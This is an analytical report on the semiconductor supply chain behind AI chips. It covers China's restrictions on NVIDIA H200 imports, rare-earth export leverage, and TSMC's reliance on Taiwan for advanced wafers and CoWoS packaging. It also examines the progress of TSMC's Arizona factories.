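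State-funded data centres came under a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new projects with any state money had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. This gives Chinese chip designers a group of customers who cannot choose NVIDIA.

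When BIS eased its export review for the H200 in January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the chip was not allowed into China, according to Reuters. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" it. Orders then stalled because no buyer could meet both governments' conditions. American officials required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Chinese officials told companies to use NVIDIA hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

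Beijing relaxed its position somewhat in July, when officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials still wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. The Information, which first reported this, put the likely total at under 200,000. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their permitted chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run that many.

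Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by then.

The American licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, according to the Financial Times, so ten companies could have bought about a million. Beijing was prepared to admit perhaps a fifth of that, and the large companies seem to have received tens of thousands. By this rough comparison, Chinese officials limited H200 sales more tightly than Washington did for most of 2026. American law is still the tighter limit on the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

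Chinese companies wanted American chips despite their government's reluctance. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

On 17 November China's commerce ministry condemned the new American rule against renting chips in foreign data centres to Chinese companies. The objection is consistent with Chinese officials' earlier advice that these companies use NVIDIA hardware mostly abroad, since the rule would stop them from renting it there.

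### Rare earths as leverage

China could refuse American chips and still bargain over American controls because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. These metals go into strong magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery, including chipmaking tools.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production lines. The two governments agreed in June to ease the flow, and the H20 licences followed in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters that the administration had made the H20 part of its deal on magnets. This is the most direct evidence that rare-earth controls changed American chip policy, although NVIDIA had also lobbied for months.

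China went further on 9 October 2025, when its commerce ministry announced that goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The method resembles the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry also said it would review applications individually when the metals were for making logic chips at 14 nm and below, which would have extended Chinese export controls to TSMC's most advanced factories.

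Most of the new controls never took effect, because China suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. In the same truce, the United States put its extension of the Entity List on hold. China kept the April licensing system, so it could slow deliveries again without passing a new rule.

American restraint lasted well into 2026. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in July that the department had added no Chinese company since October, the longest gap in over a decade. Rare earths are probably not the only reason, since Trump also wanted trade concessions. But Commerce issued the November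 2026 rule shortly before Trump met Xi again, which suggests that the rare-earth threat cannot prevent every new restriction.

### What NVIDIA sold, and what "zero" meant

China, including Hong Kong, accounted for 13% of NVIDIA's revenue in the year to January 2025. Fortune (2026) gives total revenue as $130.5 billion, so about $17 billion came from China. The later figures below cover only licensed data-centre chips, so they do not form a continuous series with these. They come from NVIDIA's annual report, The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) and AsiaOne, and the latest quarterly total comes from NVIDIA.

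| Period | Sales to China | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | About $17 billion, all products | 13% of total revenue |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | About $60 million of licensed H20s | Far below 1% of data-centre revenue |
| May to July 2026 | First H200s, less than $0.9 billion | Under 1% of data-centre revenue |
| August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | 2.2% of data-centre revenue |
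| November 2026 to January 2027 | None in the company's forecast | |

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2026 that "In China, we have now dropped to zero". He was referring to the company's share of the AI chip market, which he had said elsewhere was 95% before the controls. NVIDIA had not yet delivered any H200s under the new licences, so his statement was about right for legal sales of data-centre chips until the summer.

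Even when sales were zero, Chinese companies went on using the NVIDIA hardware they had bought in earlier years and could rent more abroad. Others got chips through intermediaries, which NVIDIA would not record as sales to China. The company can also sell graphics cards that fall below the American thresholds. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one such card, the RTX Pro 5500, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. That is about twice NVIDIA's entire Chinese revenue in the year to January 2025. These are only orders, and Beijing stopped purchases of a similar card in 2025, but if NVIDIA delivers even half of them, the halt in its Chinese sales will look brief.

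At an illustrative $20,000 each, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion, several times what NVIDIA has reported selling, so NVIDIA cannot have booked most of them as revenue. The Financial Times reported in August that NVIDIA itself was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, so the Hong Kong stock may be mostly the same chips.

### Keeping China dependent or denying it chips

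Americans who support these sales want China to keep relying on American chips, while opponents want it to have as few as possible. Huang, the most prominent supporter, argued that export controls had "largely backfired" by giving up a huge market and pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei. Kress made the commercial case in 2025, saying that NVIDIA wants every developer to build on its technology and that sales in China help make it the world standard. Lutnick and Kessler defended licensed sales on similar grounds. The reasoning is that if Chinese developers write for CUDA, Huawei earns less, its software improves more slowly, and Washington keeps something it can threaten to take away.

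Opponents of the sales include the AI company Anthropic and members of Congress from both parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department helped write the November rule. According to Rhodium Group, the opponents' case depends on AI systems that help build their successors. If such systems soon give the leader a decisive advantage, computing power is worth most in the next few years, and selling it for revenue or future influence is a bad trade. Anthropic also wants developers to be able to slow down for safety, which it thinks the United States can risk only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies expect AI to improve more gradually, so they think a temporary chip shortage in China would help the United States much less than a permanent Chinese competitor would hurt it.

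The case for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips assumes that Beijing will allow it, but in 2026 Beijing turned away most of the H200s on offer. It was promoting Huawei while American chips were available, so a refusal to sell them would have changed its course less than Huang suggested. A refusal may still have some effect. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao in the state-run Global Times, expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, because companies that had planned to run models on the H200 must now find an alternative.

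Beijing's conditions also determine what American sales achieve. If officials admit H200s mainly for training, the chips will go to the work that opponents of the sales most want to prevent, while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers get the larger and steadier business of running models. The developers who train China's leading models would keep using NVIDIA's CUDA software, but only until Chinese chips are good enough for Beijing to stop admitting H200s for training as well.

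## What company records show about Taiwan's share of the work

TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan, including the H200s that Washington licensed and Beijing held up. TSMC's accounts are the best public record of this dependence. The company breaks down its revenue every quarter by process, product type and customer region, but does not say what each factory makes or for whom.

### Who pays TSMC, and for what

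TSMC's business has shifted quickly towards AI. The figures for late 2025 come from the *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), and most of the 2026 figures come from an investor call that 张 reported in *台积电法说会*.

| | October to December 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.7 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2 nm, share of wafer revenue | None reported | 8% |
| 3 nm | 28% | 33% |
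| 5 nm (includes 4 nm) | 35% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 10% |
| High-performance computing, share of total revenue | 55% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 32% | 21% |
| North American customers | 74% | 79% |

*台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, by 张, is the source of the 79% figure. TSMC assigns revenue mainly by where the customer has its headquarters, so a chip it ships to a nearby server plant counts as North American revenue if NVIDIA ordered it. Chinese customers accounted for 9% of revenue in 2025, or about $11 billion, and the US rule of November 2026 now threatens part of that.

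"High-performance computing" is also broader than AI, since it includes processors for PCs, games consoles and mobile-phone base stations. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators alone had brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That works out at $21 billion to $23 billion.

TSMC does not name its largest customers in its annual report. Customer A accounted for 19% of revenue in 2025 and Customer B for 17%. A's spending doubled in a year while B's grew by 3%, so A is almost certainly NVIDIA and B is probably Apple. If so, NVIDIA alone paid TSMC about as much as TSMC says it earned from all AI accelerators, including those of AMD, Google and Amazon. NVIDIA also buys gaming, networking and general-purpose chips, which may explain how its payments could match that total. Nobody can therefore work out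 the number of AI chips from these accounts.

### Where the factories are

TSMC reports that its factories could process more than 17 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller wafers as fractions of the standard 12-inch size. Four large sites in Taiwan accounted for more than 13 million wafers of that capacity, or roughly three quarters. TSMC also has five older factories on the island.

| Location | Making now | Planned |
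|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Everything up to 2 nm | More 3 nm factories in 2027 and 2028; 1.4 nm |
| Arizona | 4 nm | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | Older processes | 3 nm in 2028 |
| Nanjing and Shanghai, China | 16 nm and older | |
| Washington State | Older processes | |
| Dresden, Germany | Nothing yet | 28 nm to 12 nm |

The three-quarters share understates Taiwan's importance for AI, because total capacity includes wafers for car parts and display drivers. TSMC currently makes 3 nm and 2 nm chips in volume only in Taiwan, and these chips brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. NVIDIA has become more dependent on Taiwan by moving from Blackwell, which uses a 4 nm process that TSMC also runs in Arizona, to Rubin, which uses a 3 nm process not yet available there.

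Under its current spending plans, TSMC will spread production beyond Taiwan only gradually. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70% to 80% going to advanced processes. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said the company would build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six abroad. Cost is one reason to keep production in Taiwan. TSMC expects its newer foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in later years.

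### The AI chips TSMC makes

Chip designers usually disclose their foundry at a product launch or in the risk section of an annual filing. AMD tells shareholders it relies on TSMC for all its processor and graphics wafers at 7 nm and below. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, has said in recent filings that about 95% of the wafers it buys from contract manufacturers come from TSMC.

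| Designer | Chip | Foundry and process |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Blackwell | TSMC, 4 nm |
| NVIDIA | Rubin | TSMC, 3 nm |
| AMD | MI350 series | TSMC, 3 nm and 6 nm |
| AMD | MI455X | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm |
| Google | TPU | TSMC; Google does not publish the process |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Meta | MTIA, second generation | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | TSMC, 5 nm |
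| Intel | Gaudi 3 | TSMC, 5 nm |

Intel appears in this list although it owns advanced factories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft designed their chips partly to depend less on NVIDIA, but they chose TSMC to make them and so compete with NVIDIA for the same factories.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Politicians and journalists often say that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, which Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, published in April 2021. According to the report, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%.

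This count measured how many wafers factories could process, not how many they did process or what the chips were worth. It excluded memory. It also classified processes by node name rather than transistor density. Intel's 10 nm process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7 nm, but it fell just outside the cut-off, so the United States was counted as having no capacity. In 2019, far more of the counted capacity went into phones than into AI.

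The same two organisations published a new count of capacity below 10 nm in 2024. They put Taiwan's share at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%, and expected Taiwan's to fall to 47% by 2032 as American factories opened. For that capacity, 69% is a better estimate than 90%, though it is four years old and predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

Neither number describes AI chip production well, because South Korea's share is largely Samsung capacity that AI designers seldom use. The newest American chips depend almost entirely on Taiwan. TSMC makes every 3 nm chip in the table above, and until its second Arizona factory starts production, it can make them in volume only in Taiwan. Taiwan's share of Blackwell dies is lower, but TSMC does not disclose by how much.

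### CoWoS

A designer who found another source of dies would still need someone to package them with memory. Most large AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") process for this. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, the wiring layer that connects the dies. It bonds tested processor dies and memory stacks onto that wafer, fills the gaps with resin and cuts the wafer into modules. TSMC or an outside packaging company then mounts each module on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the server.

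The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon as the interposer, and larger slabs are harder to make. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which has small silicon bridges where dies need dense connections and a cheaper wiring layer everywhere else.

TSMC measures these modules in reticles of about 850 mm², the size limit for a single die. It has made CoWoS-L modules of 3.5 reticles since 2024 and planned to start volume production of 5.5-reticle modules in 2026. Each larger module takes up about 4,700 mm² of wafer instead of 3,000, so the same number of wafers yields at least 36% fewer modules. TSMC therefore has to expand its packaging capacity considerably to keep making the same number of modules.

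Advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The company does not publish its CoWoS capacity or say who has reserved it. Analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of 2025 were around 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, and most expected well over 100,000 by the end of 2026. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that customers would need about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026, with NVIDIA taking roughly 60%, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Those shares may well have changed since, but at that level NVIDIA would leave little capacity for smaller designers.

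TSMC's CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to a reply from Wei reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). Outside packaging companies offer some relief, but the largest of them, ASE, is also Taiwanese. GlobalFoundries may bring a bigger geographical change. According to an October headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, TSMC gave the American foundry a $2 billion order for silicon interposers, a part of CoWoS that would be made in the United States for the first time.

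### Why customers cannot switch quickly

Chip designers rely on design material that works with only one foundry. TSMC gives them design kits, which describe how its transistors behave and how close together wires may run, and a library of ready-made circuits, such as memory blocks and high-speed connections, that had about 93,000 entries by 2025. A designer who switches to Samsung must find or commission equivalents, then repeat the physical layout and the checks. Staying with TSMC is much easier. For example, a layout for its coming A14 process will largely carry over to the A13 process that follows.

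The new foundry may also have lower yields. Take an 800 mm² die, of which about 65 fit on a wafer, and suppose that one foundry has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another 0.3 (both numbers are illustrative). If defects fall at random, 45% of the dies work at the first foundry and 9% at the second:

65 × 0.45 ≈ 29 good dies per wafer

65 × 0.09 ≈ 6 good dies per wafer

Real designs do better than this because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty ones. But a customer moving to the second foundry would still need far more wafers to get the same number of chips, and the foundry would struggle to catch up without large orders to learn from. New processes are expensive at first even for TSMC. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a fall in the company's gross margin to growing shipments of 2 nm chips.

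The designer then qualifies the chip by ordering trial chips, fixing what fails, and testing the working chips for months under heat and electrical stress. The package, its memory and the finished server need similar tests. Customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, according to remarks from one of its investor calls posted on SemiWiki. Developing a new process like A14, building the factories and reaching high volume takes longer, at five to seven years, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

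Companies that change foundries usually do so between chip generations. NVIDIA had Samsung make most of its 2020 gaming chips and went back to TSMC for the next generation, in 2022. Tesla is using both foundries for its AI5 chip, which is meant for cars and robots. Elon Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because each foundry turns a design into a physical layout differently. Using both protects Tesla against losing one supplier, but Tesla has to pay for much of the layout and testing twice.

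### Samsung and Intel

Samsung has the clearer record of AI orders. In July 2025 it announced a $16.5 billion contract running to 2033. Musk said the order was for Tesla's AI6 chip, to be made in Texas, and called the amount a minimum. At that value, the whole contract equals about a third of what TSMC earned in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung also makes the Groq 3, a specialised chip for running AI models that NVIDIA added to its range in 2026 after licensing technology from the start-up Groq. NVIDIA uses Samsung for this supporting product but keeps its main accelerators at TSMC.

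Intel is further behind in orders for accelerators. In 2024, Amazon agreed to have Intel make a chip that connects AI processors on its 18A process, and Microsoft chose the same process for a chip it did not describe. Intel may find it easier to enter the market through packaging. Its EMIB technology embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. A designer could buy dies from TSMC and have Intel package them outside Taiwan, which would relieve the CoWoS shortage but not reduce the dependence on TSMC's wafers.

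Musk has proposed a third alternative, a very large chip factory called Terafab. On a call in October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, and insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. He also said TSMC did not intend to leave business for others. Suppliers quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) took the call as a sign that TSMC is using its bargaining power more openly. If Terafab went ahead on Wei's terms, American customers would have another domestic factory, but TSMC would still be their supplier.

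### Server assembly

Taiwanese companies also build most AI servers, though the American supply chain depends less on Taiwan for servers than for chips. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, has put its share of the AI server market at about 40%. It and its rivals Quanta and Wistron publish their revenue every month, as Taiwanese law requires, but seldom disclose how much comes from any one customer or factory.

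Many of these factories are not in Taiwan. Foxconn builds servers in Mexico and is putting a plant for NVIDIA systems in Houston, and Wistron chose Fort Worth, Texas, for another. An assembly plant needs workers, electricity for testing and a supply of parts, and a company can equip one in a year or two. Assembly still takes skill because a rack has thousands of cables and liquid-cooling connections, and one bad joint can stop it working. Focus Taiwan reported in October that NVIDIA and Foxconn were using robots to successfully assemble more GB300 systems, which contain Blackwell chips. The United States could replace assembly lines in Taiwan much sooner than it could replace TSMC's 3 nm factories.

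### What TSMC buys from abroad

TSMC cannot make advanced chips with Taiwanese inputs alone. Besides ASML's EUV machines, it needs equipment from Tokyo Electron of Japan, which supplies nearly all the tools that coat wafers for those machines and develop the printed pattern. American companies supply much of the other equipment. TSMC said in October that equipment was in short supply, but that it had planned for this with its suppliers well in advance.

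Materials are harder to trace because TSMC's annual report lists suppliers only by letter. Three of them accounted for 55% of the company's purchases in 2025. Those purchases totaled NT$106 billion, less than a quarter of what TSMC invested in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the figure evidently excludes machinery. Annual reports from earlier in the decade named the wafer suppliers, including Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan and Siltronic of Germany. Japanese companies also make most of the light-sensitive coatings for EUV.

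South Korea mainly contributes memory, and Taiwan supplies a part for some of it. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory above it. For HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, SK Hynix has TSMC make that die, while Samsung makes its own. A Rubin package with SK Hynix memory therefore depends on Taiwan for the processors, the packaging and the base die of every memory stack.

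## What the Arizona factories make and what still goes to Taiwan

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the largest attempt to make American-designed chips outside Taiwan. One factory there has been making 4 nm chips since late 2024, and on 4 December 2026 the company began work on a fifth factory. The site can make processor dies for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but TSMC still flies them to Taiwan to turn them into working AI chips.

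### One factory running, five to come

| Building | Process | State in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; TSMC is installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction since April 2025; machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
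| Fourth factory | 2 nm and A16 | Early site work | No firm date |
| Fifth factory | Newer than A16 | Work began on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| Sixth factory | Newer than A16 | Planned | No date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |

A16 is a version of TSMC's 2 nm technology with the power wiring on the back of the wafer. The next full generation, A14, should enter production in 2028. TSMC's December announcement lists A14 among the processes for Phoenix, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the company gave no year for A14 production there. The dates for moving in machines come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

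TSMC has both delayed these schedules and brought them forward. In 2022 it planned to start 3 nm production in Phoenix in 2026. By 2024 it expected to start in 2028, but it has since moved the date up to the second half of 2027. In October, TSMC's chairman, Wei, narrowed that to the third quarter.

Apple takes much of the first factory's output. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chair, called the company TSMC Arizona's first and largest customer, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026. If they average 100 mm² (an illustrative size), about 600 good ones fit on a wafer, and Apple needs

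100 million ÷ 600 ÷ 12 ≈ 14,000 wafers a month

TSMC originally planned the first factory for 20,000 wafers a month, so Apple may be using half of it or more.

AI chips go into production later in Phoenix than in Taiwan. NVIDIA was selling large numbers of Taiwanese-made Blackwell chips by early 2025 but did not celebrate its first Phoenix-made Blackwell wafer until that October. By the time NVIDIA has qualified Rubin on Phoenix's coming 3 nm line, it may be close to launching Rubin's Taiwanese-made successor. AMD has validated its fifth-generation EPYC, a general-purpose server processor, in Phoenix. It plans to make the sixth generation on the 2 nm process there but has not given a date.

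### $265 billion pledged

TSMC announced the site in May 2020 as a $12 billion project with one factory. It raised the total to $40 billion in 2022, $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion at the December ceremony, and President Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that Wei had meant the money announced in July and that the total was still $265 billion (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026).

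TSMC has spent far less than $265 billion in Phoenix. Its worldwide capital spending from 2021 through 2026 totals about $230 billion, using the midpoint of this year's budget. The company priced the first three Phoenix factories at $65 billion and has fully equipped only one of them, so it has probably spent tens of billions of dollars there.

The rest depends on demand. In July, Wei told investors that TSMC had a plan for the latest $100 billion but no firm schedule. He expected the money to pay for "four or more" plants, counting both chip factories and packaging plants. The US government counts 12 plants in all: the six factories in the table, two packaging plants and four more whose type TSMC has not publicly specified.

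American taxpayers cover part of the cost. TSMC called supportive US investment policies "crucial to the success of this project" when it first announced the site, and Congress passed the CHIPS Act two years later. Under the act, the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans in November 2024. The department pays the grants as TSMC meets construction and production milestones, and had paid $1.5 billion by the end of 2024.

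The law's tax credit is probably worth more than the grants. In 2025, Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of qualifying costs. A $20 billion factory would earn a $7 billion credit if all its costs qualified, more than TSMC's entire grant. As the law stood in 2025, a company had to begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground in December.

### The route of a GB300 die

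In July 2026 TSMC made some of the first dies for NVIDIA's GB300 in Phoenix, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. The GB300 combines two GPUs of the Blackwell generation with a general-purpose processor, and each GPU has two large dies. A die from Phoenix travels like this:

1. TSMC prints and etches the wafer in Phoenix on its 4 nm process, then flies it to Taiwan.
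2. In Taiwan, TSMC cuts out the dies and uses CoWoS to join two good ones to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, much of it Korean.
3. After testing, the finished package goes to a server maker. If it is bound for Foxconn's plant in Houston or Wistron's in the Dallas area, it crosses the Pacific a second time.

Freight costs are trivial, since a wafer weighs little more than 100 grams and sells for close to $20,000. But the Phoenix factories offer little protection against the loss of Taiwan while shipping wafers there for packaging is the only established route. If TSMC's Taiwanese packaging lines stopped, finished dies would pile up in Arizona. Intel and Amkor, an American packaging company with large plants in South Korea, have comparable technology, but NVIDIA would have to adapt its chips to their processes and test them again before switching.

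TSMC intends to close this gap itself. In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior vice-president, told Reuters that the company still aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking in Phoenix before 2029 (*TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*).

Amkor may start packaging chips in Arizona before TSMC does. It began building a packaging plant in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2025, and said it would finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC and Amkor agreed in 2024 to work together on CoWoS in Arizona. TSMC is short of packaging capacity, so it has good reason to accept Amkor's help.

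If Amkor keeps to its schedule, an AI chip with a Phoenix die could bypass Taiwan in 2028. It would probably still need memory dies from South Korea. SK Hynix plans to open a plant in Indiana that year, but mainly to stack and package memory. The substrate under the chip would most likely come from Japan or Taiwan.

### Arizona's share of capacity

TSMC says Phoenix will make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, but does not publish its capacity at each process. Its revenue allows a rough estimate. Chips at 5 nm and newer, which include 4 nm, earned 69% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, of which wafers probably accounted for about $40 billion and packaging and other services for the rest. At an assumed average price of $20,000 a wafer, TSMC's monthly output at these processes was

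0.69 × $40 billion ÷ 3 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 460,000 wafers

If the first Phoenix factory makes between 20,000 and 30,000 wafers a month, its share is

20,000 ÷ 460,000 ≈ 4%

30,000 ÷ 460,000 ≈ 7%

At $25,000 a wafer, the range would be 5% to 8%. Arizona makes no 3 nm or 2 nm chips in volume.

The second factory would roughly double Arizona's output, but Arizona's share of TSMC's output at 5 nm and newer would grow by less if Taiwan expands too. In 2022 TSMC said the first two factories would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. If TSMC's worldwide output at 5 nm and newer has grown by 30%, to about 600,000 wafers a month, by the time the second factory reaches full speed, Arizona's share would be about 8%.

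Wei gave a much higher figure for the longer term. In April 2025 he said Arizona would have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer once the company had completed all six factories there. In January 2026 management spoke only of a "significant" share and said Taiwan would remain the main base, according to StatementDog.

Wei has also promised a "GIGAFAB cluster" in Arizona, as AZ Big Media reported. TSMC uses that name for sites that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month. If Phoenix had 100,000 a month at 2 nm and newer, and that was 30% of the total, TSMC would have

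100,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 333,000 wafers a month

That leaves 233,000 elsewhere, nearly all in Taiwan. Neither number includes the extra American plants announced in July 2026, but Taiwan's plans have also grown since April 2025.

### Cost, yield and staff

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in America vary widely. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, put it at 50% in 2022. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights estimated that a wafer cost less than 10% more to process in Phoenix than in Taiwan, because machines account for most of the cost and labour for very little. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said the same year that her company paid between 5% and 20% more for chips from Arizona. Su's range is the most useful of the three for TSMC's customers, because it describes what one of them pays.

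AI companies can easily afford that premium. A 20 per cent premium adds $4,000 to the price of a $20,000 wafer. If the wafer yields 45 large working dies, that is about $90 a die, and NVIDIA sells a package with two of them for tens of thousands of dollars. The extra cost matters more for cheap chips, and for TSMC if it cannot pass the full increase on to customers.

The Arizona subsidiary earned about NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and only NT$41 million in the third. TrendForce cited investors who expected high costs to hold back the subsidiary's profits until the second factory reached volume production. By July 2026, Chen was reporting that the first factory contributed to TSMC's profits as its output rose.

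Yields in Phoenix are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's background on the project. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the president of TSMC's US division had said early yields in Phoenix were about four percentage points higher than at similar factories in Taiwan. Both claims come from TSMC originally, but they are more credible because its customers know their own yields and keep adding products in Phoenix. However, the claims are about the 4 nm process, which TSMC had already run for years in Taiwan.

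In July 2023 TSMC postponed the opening of its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, over objections from local unions, and started production slightly ahead of the revised date.

TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* puts the time from groundbreaking to production at nearly five years, compared with about two in Taiwan. That count seems to start from the May 2020 announcement. Construction began in 2021, so building and installation took about three and a half years.

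In 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. TSMC expects to need 6,000 people for the first three factories and more than 18,000 for the whole site. It has started free training programmes and hires technicians without college degrees, but it will probably keep relying on experienced Taiwanese engineers when it introduces each new process.

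### Taiwan's rule on new processes

Taiwan's government can also slow the move. Large foreign investments by Taiwanese companies need its approval, and a 2025 amendment to the island's industrial innovation law strengthened its power to refuse those that threaten national security. At the same time, the government was planning tighter controls on exports of advanced processes, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025).

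Officials first said factories abroad must stay at least one generation behind Taiwan. Late in 2025 they described a stricter rule, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations. The first Phoenix factory complies, since its 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm generation and TSMC's newest process in Taiwan is 2 nm.

In 2027, the second factory's 3 nm process will be only one full generation behind 2 nm, unless officials count A16 as a generation of its own. A strict reading of the rule would delay later processes much further. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm in late 2025 and plans A14 for 2028. If it keeps to about three years per generation, its next two generations after A14 will arrive in roughly 2031 and 2034. Under the strict reading, Phoenix could then start 2 nm in about 2031 at the earliest and A14 in about 2034.

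TSMC wants 2 nm production in Phoenix by the end of the decade, so it must expect officials to count intermediate versions such as A16 or to make exceptions. AMD wants to be among the first customers for A14 in Arizona, which could test the policy.

Taiwan would probably get most new processes first even without the rule, because TSMC develops them there and its researchers can work directly with the engineers on the first production lines to correct problems as they appear.

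### The US–Taiwan trade deal

The United States and Taiwan announced the terms of a trade deal in January 2026 and signed a fuller agreement in February. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, with another $250 billion to bring over other parts of the chip supply chain, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

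The $500 billion total overstates the new money. In January, American officials described the second $250 billion as Taiwanese government guarantees for companies' loans. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the first $250 billion included the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in March 2025. The Commerce Department credits the deal for TSMC's further $100 billion in July, but Wei stressed demand from American customers.

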